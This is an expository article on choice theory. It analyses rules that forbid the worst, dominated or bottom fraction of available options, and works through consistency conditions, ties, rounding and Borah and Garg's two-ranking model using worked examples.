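# Rank-based hard constraints: forbidding the worst, the dominated or the bottom fraction of the available options

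## Menus, rankings, filters and the tests of consistent choice

In choice theory, the study of how agents choose from sets of options, a rank-based hard constraint is a rule that forbids an option because of how it ranks among those available at the time. Such a rule might forbid the worst option, any option that another beats in every respect, or the bottom tenth of the options. It is "hard" because no other merit can exempt an option from the rule.

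Suppose a manufacturer refuses to buy from the most polluting supplier on offer and chooses the cheapest of the rest. Two suppliers bid for an order. Supplier a would emit 2 tonnes of a pollutant and charges 100; supplier b would emit 5 tonnes and charges 80. The rule forbids b, so the manufacturer buys from a. If a third supplier, c, then bids with emissions of 9 tonnes and a price of 90, the rule forbids c instead, and the manufacturer buys from b, even though neither a nor b has changed its price or emissions. A rule with a fixed limit of, say, 4 tonnes would have rejected b both times.

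An option is something an agent could choose, here a supplier. A menu, written S or T, is the finite, non-empty set of options available on one occasion. The manufacturer faced the menu {a, b} and then {a, b, c}. The ranking is the ordering of options that the constraint uses, and a ≻ b means that a ranks above b. Unless stated otherwise, a ranking is strict (it has no ties) and complete (it covers every pair of options). The ranking of the suppliers by emissions is a ≻ b ≻ c.

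A filter is a rule F that gives, for each menu S, the non-empty set F(S) of permitted options. In the example, F({a, b}) = {a} and F({a, b, c}) = {a, b}. Because F(S) is never empty, a lone bidder is always permitted, even though it is trivially the most polluting. The second objective is the quantity that the agent maximises among the permitted options, which for the manufacturer is money saved. The final choice is what remains after filtering and then maximising.

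The economist Amartya Sen described self-imposed constraints in this two-step form in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). The agent first restricts the menu S to a permissible subset K(S), then chooses an option from K(S) such that she prefers no other member of it. Sen's K(S) corresponds to F(S) here, and the agent's preferences correspond to the second objective.

The form suits constraints of manners as well as conscience. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, mention an example of the kind that Sen used to argue against imposing internal consistency conditions on choice, in which a modest person will not take the largest piece of cake. If the pieces weigh 60 and 80 grams, the person takes the 60-gram piece. If a 100-gram piece is added, the same person takes the 80-gram piece. The person's appetite for cake is the same in both cases,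 and only the set of permitted pieces has changed. Without the two steps of ruling out the largest piece and then choosing among the rest, one would have to say that this person's preference for 80 grams over 60 comes and goes.

### Three conditions on a filter

The usual tests of consistency compare what a filter permits in one menu with what it permits in another, so they don't restrict what it permits in a single menu considered alone. They apply to any rule that picks a non-empty subset from each menu, so for now F can also stand for the choices a person finds acceptable, whatever the reasons.

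Alpha, or contraction consistency, requires that an option permitted in a menu stays permitted in every smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols:

If x ∈ S ⊆ T and x ∈ F(T), then x ∈ F(S).

*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) retells a story from the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa in which a restaurant diner violates this condition. Offered chicken or steak tartare, the diner orders chicken. When frog legs are also on the menu, the diner orders steak tartare, because a kitchen that serves frog legs is probably good enough to trust with raw beef. Steak tartare is therefore acceptable in the menu of three but not in the menu of two.

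Equivalently, alpha requires that if F forbids an option in some menu, F must still forbid it when other options are added to the menu. Alpha does allow added options to make a permitted option forbidden. The supplier case violates alpha because adding c makes b permissible.

Beta concerns options that F treats alike. If it permits two options in a menu, then in any larger menu it permits both or neither:

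If S ⊆ T and x, y ∈ F(S), then x ∈ F(T) if and only if y ∈ F(T).

Another of Schenone's examples, a traveller choosing among Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea, shows a failure. The traveller accepts only Amsterdam from Amsterdam and Brussels, but accepts either option from Brussels and Korea or from Amsterdam and Korea. From all three, the traveller accepts Amsterdam and Korea. Brussels and Korea are therefore both acceptable when they are the only options, but adding Amsterdam rules out Brussels and not Korea. Schenone gives no reason for these choices, but they follow if the traveller rates Amsterdam 10, Korea 9 and Brussels 8 and ignores any gap smaller than 2. The choices satisfy alpha on every menu, so the failure arises only because near-ties are not transitive.

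Gamma is about putting menus together. An option permitted in each of two menus must be permitted in their union:

If x ∈ F(S) and x ∈ F(T), then x ∈ F(S ∪ T).

Suppose a commuter can go home by taxi, bus or train, and permits herself a taxi only when she would otherwise depend on a single line that might break down. When only two of the three are available, she permits both. When all three are running, she rules out the taxi, because the bus and the train can each serve as a backup for the other. Gamma fails because she permits the taxi in {taxi, bus} and in {taxi, train} but not in their union. Beta also fails, because she permits both the taxi and the bus when they are the only options, but adding the train rules out the taxi and not the bus. Alpha holds because the bus and the train, which she permits in the full menu, are also permitted in every smaller menu that contains them.

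### What the conditions add up to

A filter satisfies both alpha and beta exactly when there is a complete and transitive relation R over all the options, the same for every menu, such that the filter permits just the R-best options in each menu. Complete means that R compares any two options, possibly as tied. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Schenone credits the result to Kenneth Arrow's work of 1959 and Sen's of 1971. Gray's course slides, *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*, state a version of it in terms of alpha and beta.

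Arrow's version uses a single condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. As Brandt and Harrenstein write it, for any menus S ⊆ T,

if F(T) ∩ S ≠ ∅, then F(T) ∩ S = F(S).

In words, if any options permitted in the large menu remain in the small one, then the small menu permits exactly those remaining options. The equality combines two inclusions. The first is alpha, which says that F(T) ∩ S lies inside F(S). The second says that F(S) lies inside F(T) whenever F(T) and S overlap. Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, call this second condition beta-plus and trace it to Georges Bordes. They note that beta-plus is stronger than beta in general and equivalent to it when alpha holds.

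Given alpha, beta and beta-plus are equivalent. Assume alpha and beta, and let x belong to both F(T) and S. By alpha, x is in F(S). If y is any other member of F(S), then beta implies that y is in F(T), because x is. Hence F(S) ⊆ F(T), which is beta-plus. Conversely, assume beta-plus, and let x and y be in F(S) and x be in F(T). Then x is in both F(T) and S, so F(S) ⊆ F(T) by beta-plus. Hence y is in F(T), as beta requires.

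The fixed limit of 4 tonnes is a filter that passes, provided it permits every supplier on a menu where all of them exceed the limit. It then permits only a from {a, b}, both from {b, c}, and only a from {a, b, c}. The relation R behind it has two tiers, with suppliers under the limit tied at the top and all others tied below. This filter permits b from {b, c} but not from {a, b}, so a consistent filter can permit an option on one menu and forbid it on another. However, it cannot forbid b in {a, b} and then permit it when c is added.

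The theorem assumes a filter defined on every finite menu, including all the pairs and triples. A filter known only from a few occasions might agree with several orderings. Also, the theorem derives R from which options the filter permits, so R need not match the ranking ≻ used in the constraint. For example, a filter that permits everything satisfies alpha and beta with all options tied in R, whatever ≻ is.

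Sen proved in 1971 that alpha and gamma together give a weaker guarantee. An option is permitted in a menu S exactly when it is permitted in every two-option menu that pairs it with another member of S.

F(S) = {x ∈ S : x ∈ F({x, y}) for every y ∈ S}.

Brandt and Harrenstein state the result for a binary relation whose strict part contains no cycles, which ensures that every menu has at least one option that nothing else in the menu beats. The result does not require full transitivity, as the traveller's choices show. The traveller accepts each of Amsterdam and Korea in both of its pairings, but rejects Brussels when it is paired with Amsterdam. The formula therefore correctly predicts that the traveller accepts Amsterdam and Korea from the full menu. It fails for the commuter, who accepts the taxi in both of its pairings but rejects it when all three options are available.

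The formula suggests a way to test a filter, which is to work out what it permits from each pair, use those results to predict what it permits from larger menus, and compare the predictions with what it does. The comparison is needed because a filter's choices can be consistent across all pairs but not on larger menus. Schenone describes a shopper who picks apples over bananas, kiwis and dates when offered each pair, is indifferent between bananas and kiwis, and picks either of those over dates. These choices form a complete and transitive ordering with dates at the bottom. Yet from all four fruits the shopper accepts apples and dates. This violates alpha, because the shopper accepts dates from the full menu but rejects them in every pair.

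A filter that satisfies alpha and beta picks the best from a single ordering, so its choices from pairs also determine its choices from larger menus, and it satisfies gamma. The converse fails, as the traveller shows. For gamma on its own, Brandt and Dong, crediting Christopher Tyson's 2008 work, show that a filter satisfies it exactly when the filter picks the unbeaten options of a relation that may vary from menu to menu, provided that a strict preference in one menu still holds when other options are removed. Adding an option can therefore turn a strict preference into a tie, and removing it can restore the preference. Brandt and Dong's three-option illustration has the same pattern of permissions as the supplier case.

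### Is the filter consistent, and is the final choice?

The discussion so far concerns the set F(S), but the manufacturer buys from one supplier, and the consistency of those purchases across menus must be checked separately. Let c(S) be the final choice from S, and assume that the second objective has no ties. Beta restricts only choices that pick two or more options together, so it holds automatically for c, which always picks one. Alpha alone therefore determines whether one fixed ordering could account for all the final choices.

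For final choices, alpha fails exactly when there is a reversal, meaning that adding or removing a third option switches the final choice between two options that stay available. Every reversal violates alpha, because the option chosen from the larger menu is still in the smaller one but is not chosen there. Conversely, suppose that c(T) = x but that c picks something else from a smaller menu S that still contains x. If we delete the options outside S from T one at a time, the final choice must at some deletion first move away from x, to some y. Both x and y are available before and after that deletion, so the switch is a reversal.

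If the filter satisfies both alpha and beta, no reversal can occur. Such a filter keeps the options ranked highest by a single ordering R, and the second objective chooses among them. Together, the two steps maximise one ordering, which compares options by R first and uses the second objective only to break ties.

Alpha and gamma are not enough for this. Suppose the traveller has a second objective, the quality of the food, which is best in Brussels, next best in Korea and worst in Amsterdam. The filter is Schenone's, but the second objective and the final choices are this report's additions.

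| Menu | Permitted | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Brussels | Amsterdam | Amsterdam |
| Brussels, Korea | Brussels, Korea | Brussels |
| Amsterdam, Korea | Amsterdam, Korea | Korea |
| Amsterdam, Brussels, Korea | Amsterdam, Korea | Korea |

The traveller chooses Brussels when the only options are Brussels and Korea, but switches to Korea when Amsterdam is added. The choices from pairs also form a cycle, with Amsterdam chosen over Brussels, Brussels over Korea and Korea over Amsterdam, even though the filter relies only on pairwise comparisons. The cycle arises because the second objective decides only between options that are nearly tied in the filter, and some pairs are nearly tied while others are not.

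An inconsistent filter can also produce consistent final choices. In the supplier example, if b's price rises from 80 to 120 and nothing else changes, the filter still forbids b when only a and b bid and allows b when c joins them, so it still fails alpha. But the manufacturer now buys from a whenever a bids, and from b when the only bidders are b and c. Those purchases fit the ordering a, b, c, so someone who saw only the invoices could not tell that the filter was inconsistent.

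## Specifying the rule: the ranking, the list of options and the exceptions

Before "never choose the worst option" can work as a filter, someone has to decide what makes one option worse than another, what counts as a separate option, and what happens when several options tie for last or only one is available. A ban on a bottom fraction also needs a rounding rule.

### Which ranking to use

If the filter and the second objective rank options alike, excluding the worst never changes what a maximiser chooses. On a menu of two or more unequal options, the best option is not the worst, so the filter permits it, and it is still the best of those that remain.

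This proof requires only that the filter keep the top-ranked option, so it also covers a ban on the bottom half, or on the bottom nine out of ten. A similar result holds for incomplete rankings. Bhardwaj and Manocha (2021), in *Choice by Rejection*, study agents who first reject every option that ranks below another available option and above none. They note that such agents never reject a maximal option, meaning one that no other available option ranks above. If the second objective agrees with the ranking wherever the ranking compares two options, the agent's favourite must be maximal, because any option ranked above it would also beat it on the second objective. The favourite therefore survives the filter, and the agent's choice is again unchanged.

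Forbidding the worst option changes a maximiser's choice exactly when its favourite is the option that the constraint ranks last. In the supplier example, b was always the cheapest bidder but was the dirtiest only until c joined, so the rule changed only the first purchase.

Suppose the manufacturer instead counts pollution as part of the cost, at 7 per tonne. The totals are then 114 for a, 115 for b and 153 for c, which is the same order as the emissions ranking, so the rule has no effect. At 2 per tonne the totals are 104, 90 and 108. The manufacturer now prefers b, and the rule matters again when only a and b bid.

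To constrain a maximiser, the ranking therefore has to differ from the second objective, for example by ordering options by harm, risk or burden on other people. *Torn between want and should* (Borah and Garg, 2020) gives each person two strict rankings. The constraint uses her ranking of what she thinks she should do, and her ranking of what she wants to do serves as the second objective. In the paper's example, a dieter turns down a cola when the only serving is 300 ml, but orders that serving when the menu also has a 750 ml one, which she thinks she should avoid even more.

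A rule must specify how to measure a concern such as risk, because different measures can rank the options differently. Suppose a haulier must rule out the riskiest of three routes for a dangerous load. Route p has a 10% chance of an accident that would injure one person, route q a 1% chance of one that would injure 20, and route r a 5% chance of one that would injure 5. The rule forbids p if risk means the chance of an accident, q if it means the number of people an accident would injure, and r if it means the expected number of injuries, which is 0.1 for p, 0.2 for q and 0.25 for r.

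Once the haulier has chosen a measure, the rule depends only on the order of the routes. Any other measure that puts them in the same order rules out the same routes, so a person can apply the rule knowing which option is worse without knowing by how much. A gap of 0.1 tonnes between two suppliers therefore has the same effect as a gap of 500 tonnes.

The redundancy result also assumes that the agent maximises. *Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019) describes agents whose choice from a menu S need only be among its top k(S) options, for instance in the top fifth. Excluding only the worst option is the weakest requirement of this kind that excludes anything, with k(S) one less than the number of options. This rule can help an agent who picks carelessly, even if it ranks the options in the same way as whoever judges the result. Someone who picks at random from options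 worth 10, 6 and 2 gets 6 on average, or 8 if the rule removes the worst. The rule makes no difference to an agent who already keeps to the top fifth.

### What counts as one option

Suppose that a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and that the rule excludes the bottom half, so it permits a and b. If we split d into three variants that all still rank below c, the menu has six options and the three variants make up the bottom half, so the rule now permits c as well. If c is the best on the second objective, the final choice switches to c, although a, b and c are no better or worse than before. If we instead split a into three variants, the bottom half is b, c and d, so the rule forbids b.

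One test explains both results. When the rule rounds half a menu down to a whole number, it permits an option exactly when at least as many options rank below it as above it. Let m options rank above x and k below, so that the menu has m + k + 1 options. The rule permits x when k is at least (m + k + 1)/2, rounded down. If m + k is even, the condition becomes k ≥ (m + k)/2, which is k ≥ m. If m + k is odd, it becomes k ≥ m + 1, which is equivalent to k ≥ m because m and k cannot then be equal. Anyone who controls the list can therefore make any option permissible by adding enough lower-ranked variants.

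Whether d is one option or three is an example of what philosophers call the problem of individuating alternatives. Suppose d is a supplier who can deliver on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. "Buy from d" and "buy from d for delivery on Tuesday" are both things the manufacturer could do. One could also specify the hour and the method of payment, and there is no obvious place to stop. This rarely matters for a maximiser, because listing an option three times does not make it better, but a rule that counts options gives different results for different lists.

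The size of the steps between options raises the same difficulty. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another. Borah and Garg consider a version of this experiment that the economist John List ran in 2007, in which the dictator could give up to $5 in steps of 50 cents. Suppose she wants to keep as much as possible, but her conscience ranks larger gifts above smaller ones and rules out the two smallest, $0 and 50 cents. She then gives $1. With steps of 25 cents, the two smallest gifts would be $0 and 25 cents, so she would give only 50 cents.

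Borah and Garg find it hard to see why she would rule out a gift on the coarser list but not on the finer one. If they are right, she must still rule out $0 and 50 cents, and therefore the 25 cents between them. That is at least three gifts, so a ban on a fixed number of options has to change its number when someone refines the list. A ban on a fixed fraction does better. Two elevenths of 21 gifts is about 3.8, so she rules out three gifts if she rounds down and four if she rounds up.

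Voting theorists call immunity to this kind of duplication independence of clones. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, proposed it as a generalisation of immunity to vote splitting, in which similar candidates divide their supporters and let a rival win. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks together, with no other candidate between them. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, describe the condition as "not materially affected by the replication of a candidate".

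The closest parallel to a bottom-half rule is the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A wins by 3 points to 2. Now suppose there is also a clone of B that every voter ranks just below B. A gets 6 points, two from each of the first three voters. B gets 7, one from each of those three and two from each of the others, so B wins. Like c in the earlier example, B benefits from having more options below it.

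We can adapt the criterion to filters with two requirements. First, splitting an option into variants that are adjacent in the ranking should not change whether the filter permits any other option. Second, if the filter forbade the original option, it should forbid all the variants. Excluding the bottom half fails the first requirement, as c shows. Excluding only the worst option meets the first but fails the second, because splitting d into d₁ ≻ d₂ ≻ d₃ leaves only d₃ forbidden.

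Merging options that tie both in the ranking and on the second objective would handle the three delivery days, if nobody cares about the day, but not variants that differ slightly. A rule that also merges near-equals has the same problem the traveller had with near-ties. If 5 tonnes counts as the same as 5.1, and 5.1 as the same as 5.2, a long enough series of bids would merge a supplier at 5 tonnes with one at 9. The manufacturer could instead allow one entry per supplier, but would then have to decide how to rank a supplier whose bids differ.

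A rule can also distinguish options too finely. For example, it might treat taking an 80-gram piece of cake when it is the largest as a different option from taking it when a larger piece is on the plate. If every option's description includes its whole menu, no option appears in two menus. Alpha, beta and gamma restrict only what happens to an option that reappears, so they then hold automatically and no longer test anything.

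Finally, the agent must decide whether to rank the whole menu or a shortlist. *A Model of Choice with Minimal Compromise* (Vázquez Corte, 2020) describes a diner who lists the pizzas that tie as her favourites, Hawaiian, supreme, veggie and four cheeses. Her partner then vetoes the one he likes least, the supreme. Suppose the restaurant also sells an anchovy pizza, which is not one of her favourites and which he likes even less than the supreme. A veto over the whole menu would remove the anchovy pizza and leave the supreme available.

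### Ties and single-option menus

Taken literally, a ban on the worst forbids any option that does not rank above another option in the menu. It therefore forbids every option when there is only one or when they all tie. In both cases F(S) would be empty, which the definition of a filter does not allow.

*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) uses the term *decisiveness* for the requirement that every menu yield some choice. Choice theorists usually build this requirement into their definitions, though according to the paper, dropping it can be useful when people may avoid or delay a difficult decision. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2021) drop it for moral reasons, studying choice functions that may select nothing and so can represent menus with no justifiable option. Neither reason supports the literal ban, which would forbid a lone supplier with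 no emissions even though that supplier is an easy and justifiable choice.

Several exceptions avoid the problem, and they differ in how they treat ties. Bhardwaj and Manocha reject an option only if it ranks below at least one other option and above none. Their rule excludes every option tied for worst but removes nothing when all the options tie, and it needs no separate clause for a lone option. It also works with an incomplete ranking. If a hiring committee cannot compare one applicant's publications with anyone else's, that applicant ranks below nobody and is not rejected.

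Another approach excludes an option only when it is the unique worst. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, analyse the mirror image, a person who takes the second largest item if one item is uniquely the largest, and otherwise takes one of the largest. A third approach avoids ties by using a strict ranking for the exclusion. Borah and Garg take this approach, as does Vázquez Corte, and both papers make an explicit exception when there is only one option.

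To compare the versions, suppose supplier a emits 2 tonnes and suppliers b and e emit 5 tonnes each. The table shows which suppliers each version permits.

| Version of the rule | {b} | {b, e} | {a, b} | {a, b, e} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal ban | none | none | a | a |
| Exclude all tied worst, if something ranks above them | b | b, e | a | a |
| Exclude only a unique worst, and never a lone option | b | b, e | a | a, b, e |
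| Break the tie in favour of b, then exclude one, and never a lone option | b | b | a | a, b |

The versions differ most clearly when e, which is as dirty as b, is added to a and b. The unique-worst version then permits both b and e. That would be odd in a rule about pollution, since adding e does not make b any cleaner. It makes more sense as a rule of manners. Lahiri (2000), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Choosing The Second Best*, reads Baigent and Gaertner's person as someone who gives up a unique best outcome out of politeness. If two pieces of cake are equally large, taking one leaves the other for somebody else, so politeness permits it.

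Excluding all the options tied for worst prevents exact copies of b from making it permissible, but it can leave very few options. If one supplier emits 2 tonnes and 99 emit 5, only one supplier out of 100 is permitted. Near-copies can also still make b permissible, as a bid at 5.01 tonnes would.

How often the single-option exception applies depends on whether doing nothing counts as an option. In the cola example, Borah and Garg count "no cola" as an option, so a dieter who sees only a small cola has two options, and the rule forbids the cola. If only drinks counted, the small cola would be the sole option and the exception would permit it. Similarly, if a manufacturer has only one bidder but placing no order counts as an option, with emissions of zero, the rule forbids buying from that bidder.

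### Fractions and infinite menus

A rule that forbids the bottom ten per cent of options needs a rounding method, because ten per cent of seven options, for example, is 0.7. If the rule rounds down, it forbids nothing until the list has ten options. If it rounds up, it forbids at least one option in every list, even when the list has only one.

If a rule forbids the bottom fraction p of a menu of n options, with p below 1, rounding pn down always leaves at least one option, because pn is less than n. Rounding up forbids the whole menu whenever pn is greater than n − 1, or equivalently when n is less than 1/(1 − p). A ban on the bottom 90%, rounded up, therefore forbids every option in menus of nine or fewer. The usual repair is to cap the number of exclusions at n − 1. The choice of rounding also determines how large a menu must be before the rule has any effect, but neither convention fixes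 the consistency failures of fraction rules in general.

The wording also matters, because "exclude the bottom half" and "permit the top half" can give different results. With five options and rounding down, the first permits three and the second permits two. Ties can also straddle the cut-off. If a ranks first, b and c tie, and d ranks last, the bottom half consists of d and one of the tied pair. The rule must then permit both b and c, exclude both, or break the tie. A rule that always excludes the whole tied group will again forbid everything when all the options tie.

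Rounding requires a finite menu, and a ban on the worst option may also need one. A finite menu with a strict, complete ranking always has a worst option, because anyone who keeps moving to a lower option eventually runs out of options. An infinite menu may not have one. Suppose the dictator can give any amount above zero, up to $5, in arbitrarily small fractions of a cent. Whatever she gives, she could have given less, so no gift is the worst and the ban forbids nothing.

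Adding the option of giving nothing helps little, because the rule then forbids only a gift of $0. If money can be divided without limit, a dictator who wants to keep as much as possible has no best choice, since she could always give a smaller positive amount. If money comes in whole cents, she gives one cent.

Counting can't pick out the bottom fraction of an infinite menu, so the rule needs a measure of size. It might exclude gifts in the lower half of the range from $0 to $5, those under $2.50. But in List's version, a dictator who gives nothing has $10 and the recipient has $5, so one could equally measure generosity by the ratio of the recipient's money to the dictator's. That ratio rises from 0.5 to 2 as the gift rises from $0 to $5, and it reaches its midpoint of 1.25 at a gift of about $3.33. The two measures rank every gift in the same order but put different gifts in the bottom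 half.

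## Excluding the worst option

When the ranking is strict and complete, every finite menu has exactly one worst option, so a rule that forbids it needs no policy on ties and no rounding. It needs an exception only for a menu of one:

F(S) = S without its lowest-ranked option, if S has two or more options; F({x}) = {x}.

Equivalently, in a menu of two or more options, the filter permits an option exactly when another option in the menu ranks below it. This wording makes the proofs shorter.

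The filter fails alpha, as the supplier example showed. With a ≻ b ≻ c, it permits b in {a, b, c}, where c is worst, but forbids b in {a, b}, where b is worst.

The same thing can happen to any option that is neither first nor last in its menu, though not equally often. Suppose the filter permits x in a menu T, where m options rank above x. The filter forbids x in a smaller menu if that menu contains x, at least one of those m options, and none of the options below x. There are 2ᵐ − 1 such menus. For the top option, m is 0, so the filter doesn't forbid it in any smaller menu. In a menu of ten, each option belongs to 511 smaller menus. The filter forbids the fifth-ranked option in 15 of them and the ninth-ranked option in 255.

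A filter that forbids the worst option permits nine options from a menu of ten. With only two options, it permits only the better one, so on pairs it behaves like a maximiser of ≻. Sen's formula, which predicts what a filter permits in larger menus from what it permits in pairs, would therefore wrongly predict that it permits only the top option from the menu of ten.

### Adding options: why beta and gamma hold

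An option that ranks above another in a menu still does when more options are added. Adding options to a menu of two or more therefore never makes the filter forbid an option it permitted before. Beta and gamma both follow from this.

The filter also satisfies beta. Suppose it permits two different options, x and y, in S, and let T be a larger menu containing S. Since S has at least two options, x and y each have something below them in S, and therefore in T, so the filter permits both in T. Beta would also have allowed it to forbid both.

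To verify gamma, suppose the filter permits x in both S and T. If either menu has more than one option, it contains an option ranked below x, and so does S ∪ T. Otherwise, both menus are {x}, and so is their union. In either case, the filter permits x in S ∪ T.

Adding an option can make an existing one forbidden only if the existing one was alone. The filter permits b when it is the only option, but forbids it once a better option, a, is added. If there are at least two options before and after the change, adding options can only make forbidden ones permitted, and removing options can only make permitted ones forbidden. This conflicts with alpha, which requires a permitted option to stay permitted when others are removed.

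The filter also satisfies beta-plus, a stronger condition than beta. Beta-plus says that if T permits anything from the smaller menu S, then T permits everything that S permits. When S has two or more options, T always permits everything that S permits. When S is {x}, the condition applies only if T permits x, and it then holds because x is all that S permits. Arrow's weak axiom combines two inclusions, beta-plus and alpha, and the filter fails only alpha.

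Vázquez Corte uses beta-plus, under another name, to characterise the choices of the diner whose partner vetoes a pizza. He says the diner's rule is, to his knowledge, the first choice function that satisfies beta but not alpha. There are earlier examples if we count rules that pick a single option, which satisfy beta automatically. One is the rule of always taking the second best, which fails alpha and which Lahiri axiomatised in 2000.

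### Removing options and filtering in batches

Going from {a, b, c} to {a, b} removes an option that the agent could not have chosen anyway. Only removals of this kind cause the problem. Removing a permitted option leaves the worst option unchanged, so the filter still permits every other option it permitted before. Removing the forbidden option from a menu of three or more makes the next-worst option the worst, so the filter forbids that one instead.

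Applying the policy twice can exclude more options than applying it once, which matters when someone shortens a list before choosing from it. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing office receives bids from a, b and c, strikes out c as the dirtiest, and sends the other two to a second office that follows the same policy. The second office strikes out b, leaving one supplier where the policy permitted two. Repeated often enough, the policy reduces any list to its top option, as Bhardwaj and Manocha point out for their own rule of rejecting minimal options. The second office therefore has to know either that the first has already applied the policy or which bids the first removed.

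Borah and Garg make the same point by comparing the filter with two kinds of filter from research on limited attention, where F(S) is the set of options that a person notices. With an attention filter, removing an option that the person overlooks does not change what she notices. Excluding the worst is not an attention filter, as b shows. It is also not a competition filter, which is a filter that satisfies alpha.

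Filtering in batches causes a similar problem. Let a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. Filtering all four at once leaves a, b and c. Filtering {a, b} and {c, d} separately leaves a and c, and filtering those two together leaves only a. Excluding the worst therefore violates what choice theorists call path independence, which requires that filtering in batches, and then filtering the survivors together, always gives the same result as filtering everything at once.

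The number of survivors depends on how many batches there are. Suppose n options are divided into at least two batches, k of which contain two or more options. Each of those k batches loses one option, and the final round removes one more, so n − k − 1 survive. Filtering twelve suppliers in four batches of three leaves seven, whereas filtering all twelve together leaves eleven.

The division into batches can also affect which options survive. Suppose six options are ranked a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ f. If the batches are {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, the first round removes c and f, and the final round removes e. That leaves a, b and d, so d survives even though it ranks below c, which was removed. If the batches are {a, d, e} and {b, c, f}, the first round removes e and f, the final round removes d, and c survives. Whoever sorts the options into batches can therefore influence the result without changing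 any option or the ranking.

### Harm and welfare

So far only the filter has been at work. To see what it does to an agent's final choices, suppose that the agent must not take the most harmful option available and otherwise maximises welfare. Three options might come up:

| Option | Welfare | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 8 |
| b | 7 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 9 |

The constraint ranks options from least to most harmful, here b ≻ a ≻ d. When the options are {a, b}, the filter forbids a, and the agent takes b. When d is added, the filter forbids d instead, and the agent takes a.

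| Menu | Forbidden | Final choice | Welfare | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | b | 7 | 3 |
| a, d | d | a | 10 | 8 |
| b, d | d | b | 7 | 3 |
| a, b, d | d | a | 10 | 8 |

Adding d raises the harm that the agent causes from 3 to 8, although d is the worst of the three in both harm and welfare and the agent never takes it. This happens because d's harm exceeds 8. A harm of 8.01 would be enough, and d's welfare makes no difference because the filter forbids d. If d's harm were 5, the filter would forbid a and the agent would take b, as it does without d. Anyone who wants the agent to take a therefore only has to add a more harmful option to the list.

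A pair of options can reverse in this way exactly when the two rankings disagree about it and some possible option ranks below both in the constraint's ranking. Suppose the constraint ranks x above y. If y is better on the second objective, the agent takes x from {x, y}, because the filter forbids y, but takes y once a third option that ranks below y is added. If x is also better on the second objective, the agent never takes y while x is available. Whenever the filter permits y, some available option ranks below y, so the filter permits x too, and the agent prefers x to y.

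In the example, that applies only to the pair a and b, but it can apply to many more pairs. If there are ten options and the second objective ranks them in the opposite order to the constraint, the two rankings disagree about all 45 pairs. Nine of those pairs include the option that the constraint ranks last, which has nothing below it, so only the other 36 can reverse.

### Borah and Garg's model

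Borah and Garg studied this procedure in their 2020 paper about the dieter and the cola, with the "should" ranking as the constraint and the "want" ranking as the second objective. They call it the ego preserving heuristic, after Freud's picture of an ego that mediates between desire and conscience. Their 2021 journal version, *Eliminate the normative worst, then choose*, describes the two rankings as norms and tastes.

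Their main result concerns an observer who sees one final choice from every menu but neither of the rankings. The choices could have come from this procedure exactly when they meet three conditions:

- Never Chosen: if an option loses every pairwise choice against the other members of a menu, the agent does not choose it from that menu.
- No Binary Cycles: if the agent chooses x over y and y over z, she chooses x over z, and likewise for longer chains.
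- A weakened form of the weak axiom: suppose that she chooses x from S, that she chooses y from some menu of two or more options inside S, and that she chooses x from some menu of two or more options inside T. Then she does not choose y from T.

The first two hold because pairwise choices follow the should ranking. An option that loses every pairwise choice is at the bottom of that ranking, so the filter forbids it, and the choices cannot form a cycle because the ranking is transitive.

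The third condition depends on when a choice reveals a preference. For a maximiser, choosing x when y is available always shows that x is better than y. Here, it may show only that the filter had forbidden y. An observer can rule that out if the agent ever chooses y from a smaller menu of at least two options inside S, because an option that ranks last in S also ranks last in every smaller menu that contains it. Choosing x from S then shows that she wants x more than y, so she cannot choose y from T if x is not the worst option there.

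The agent's choices in the harm example satisfy the condition. Taking b from {a, b} is not evidence about welfare, because that menu contains no pair from which the agent takes a. Taking a from {a, b, d} is evidence, because that menu contains the pair {a, b}, from which the agent takes b. An agent would break the condition by taking a when d is added to a and b, but b when the added option is instead e, which is also more harmful than both. The filter permits a and b in both cases, so under the procedure the choice between them cannot depend on which option is forbidden. Borah and Garg use an example with this pattern to show that the third condition does not follow from the other two.

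#### What the choices reveal

An observer who saw only pairwise choices could infer the whole should ranking but nothing about the want ranking, and would conclude that the agent minimises harm. Choices from menus of three reveal the want ranking. If w is the option that the should ranking places last overall, the filter forbids w in {x, y, w}, and the agent takes whichever of x and y it wants more. Only w's place in the want ranking remains unknown, because the agent never takes w from a menu of two or more.

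With n possible options, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 three-option menus that include w, for a total of (n − 1)². For ten options, 81 choices are enough to predict the agent's choice from each of the 1,023 menus, provided that it follows the procedure.

A record of choices can rule the constraint out, but even a complete one cannot prove that the agent has it. Borah and Garg also prove that any final choices the procedure can produce could have come from someone who has only one ranking but overlooks some options. Suppose a person always prefers option a to b and b to d, but notices a only when d is also available. Her choices match the agent's in every row of the table. Borah and Garg argue that the difference matters to a policymaker, who might help the inattentive person by making option a easier to notice, but should leave alone someone who is balancing two rankings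 as well as she can.

#### Losing after winning every pair

In the table, b beats a and b beats d, yet the agent takes a from the full menu. Economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti showed in 2007 that if an agent's single choices violate the weak axiom, then either some option wins every pairwise choice in a menu but is not chosen from the full menu, or the pairwise choices form a cycle. Borah and Garg's agent can violate the axiom only in the first way, whereas the near-ties of the traveller choosing among Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea led to a cycle.

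The option chosen from the full menu can lose nearly all of its pairwise choices. In the earlier example of ten options with opposed rankings, the filter forbids only the tenth, and the second objective then selects the ninth, which loses eight of its nine pairwise choices. Never Chosen permits this because it excludes only an option that loses all nine.

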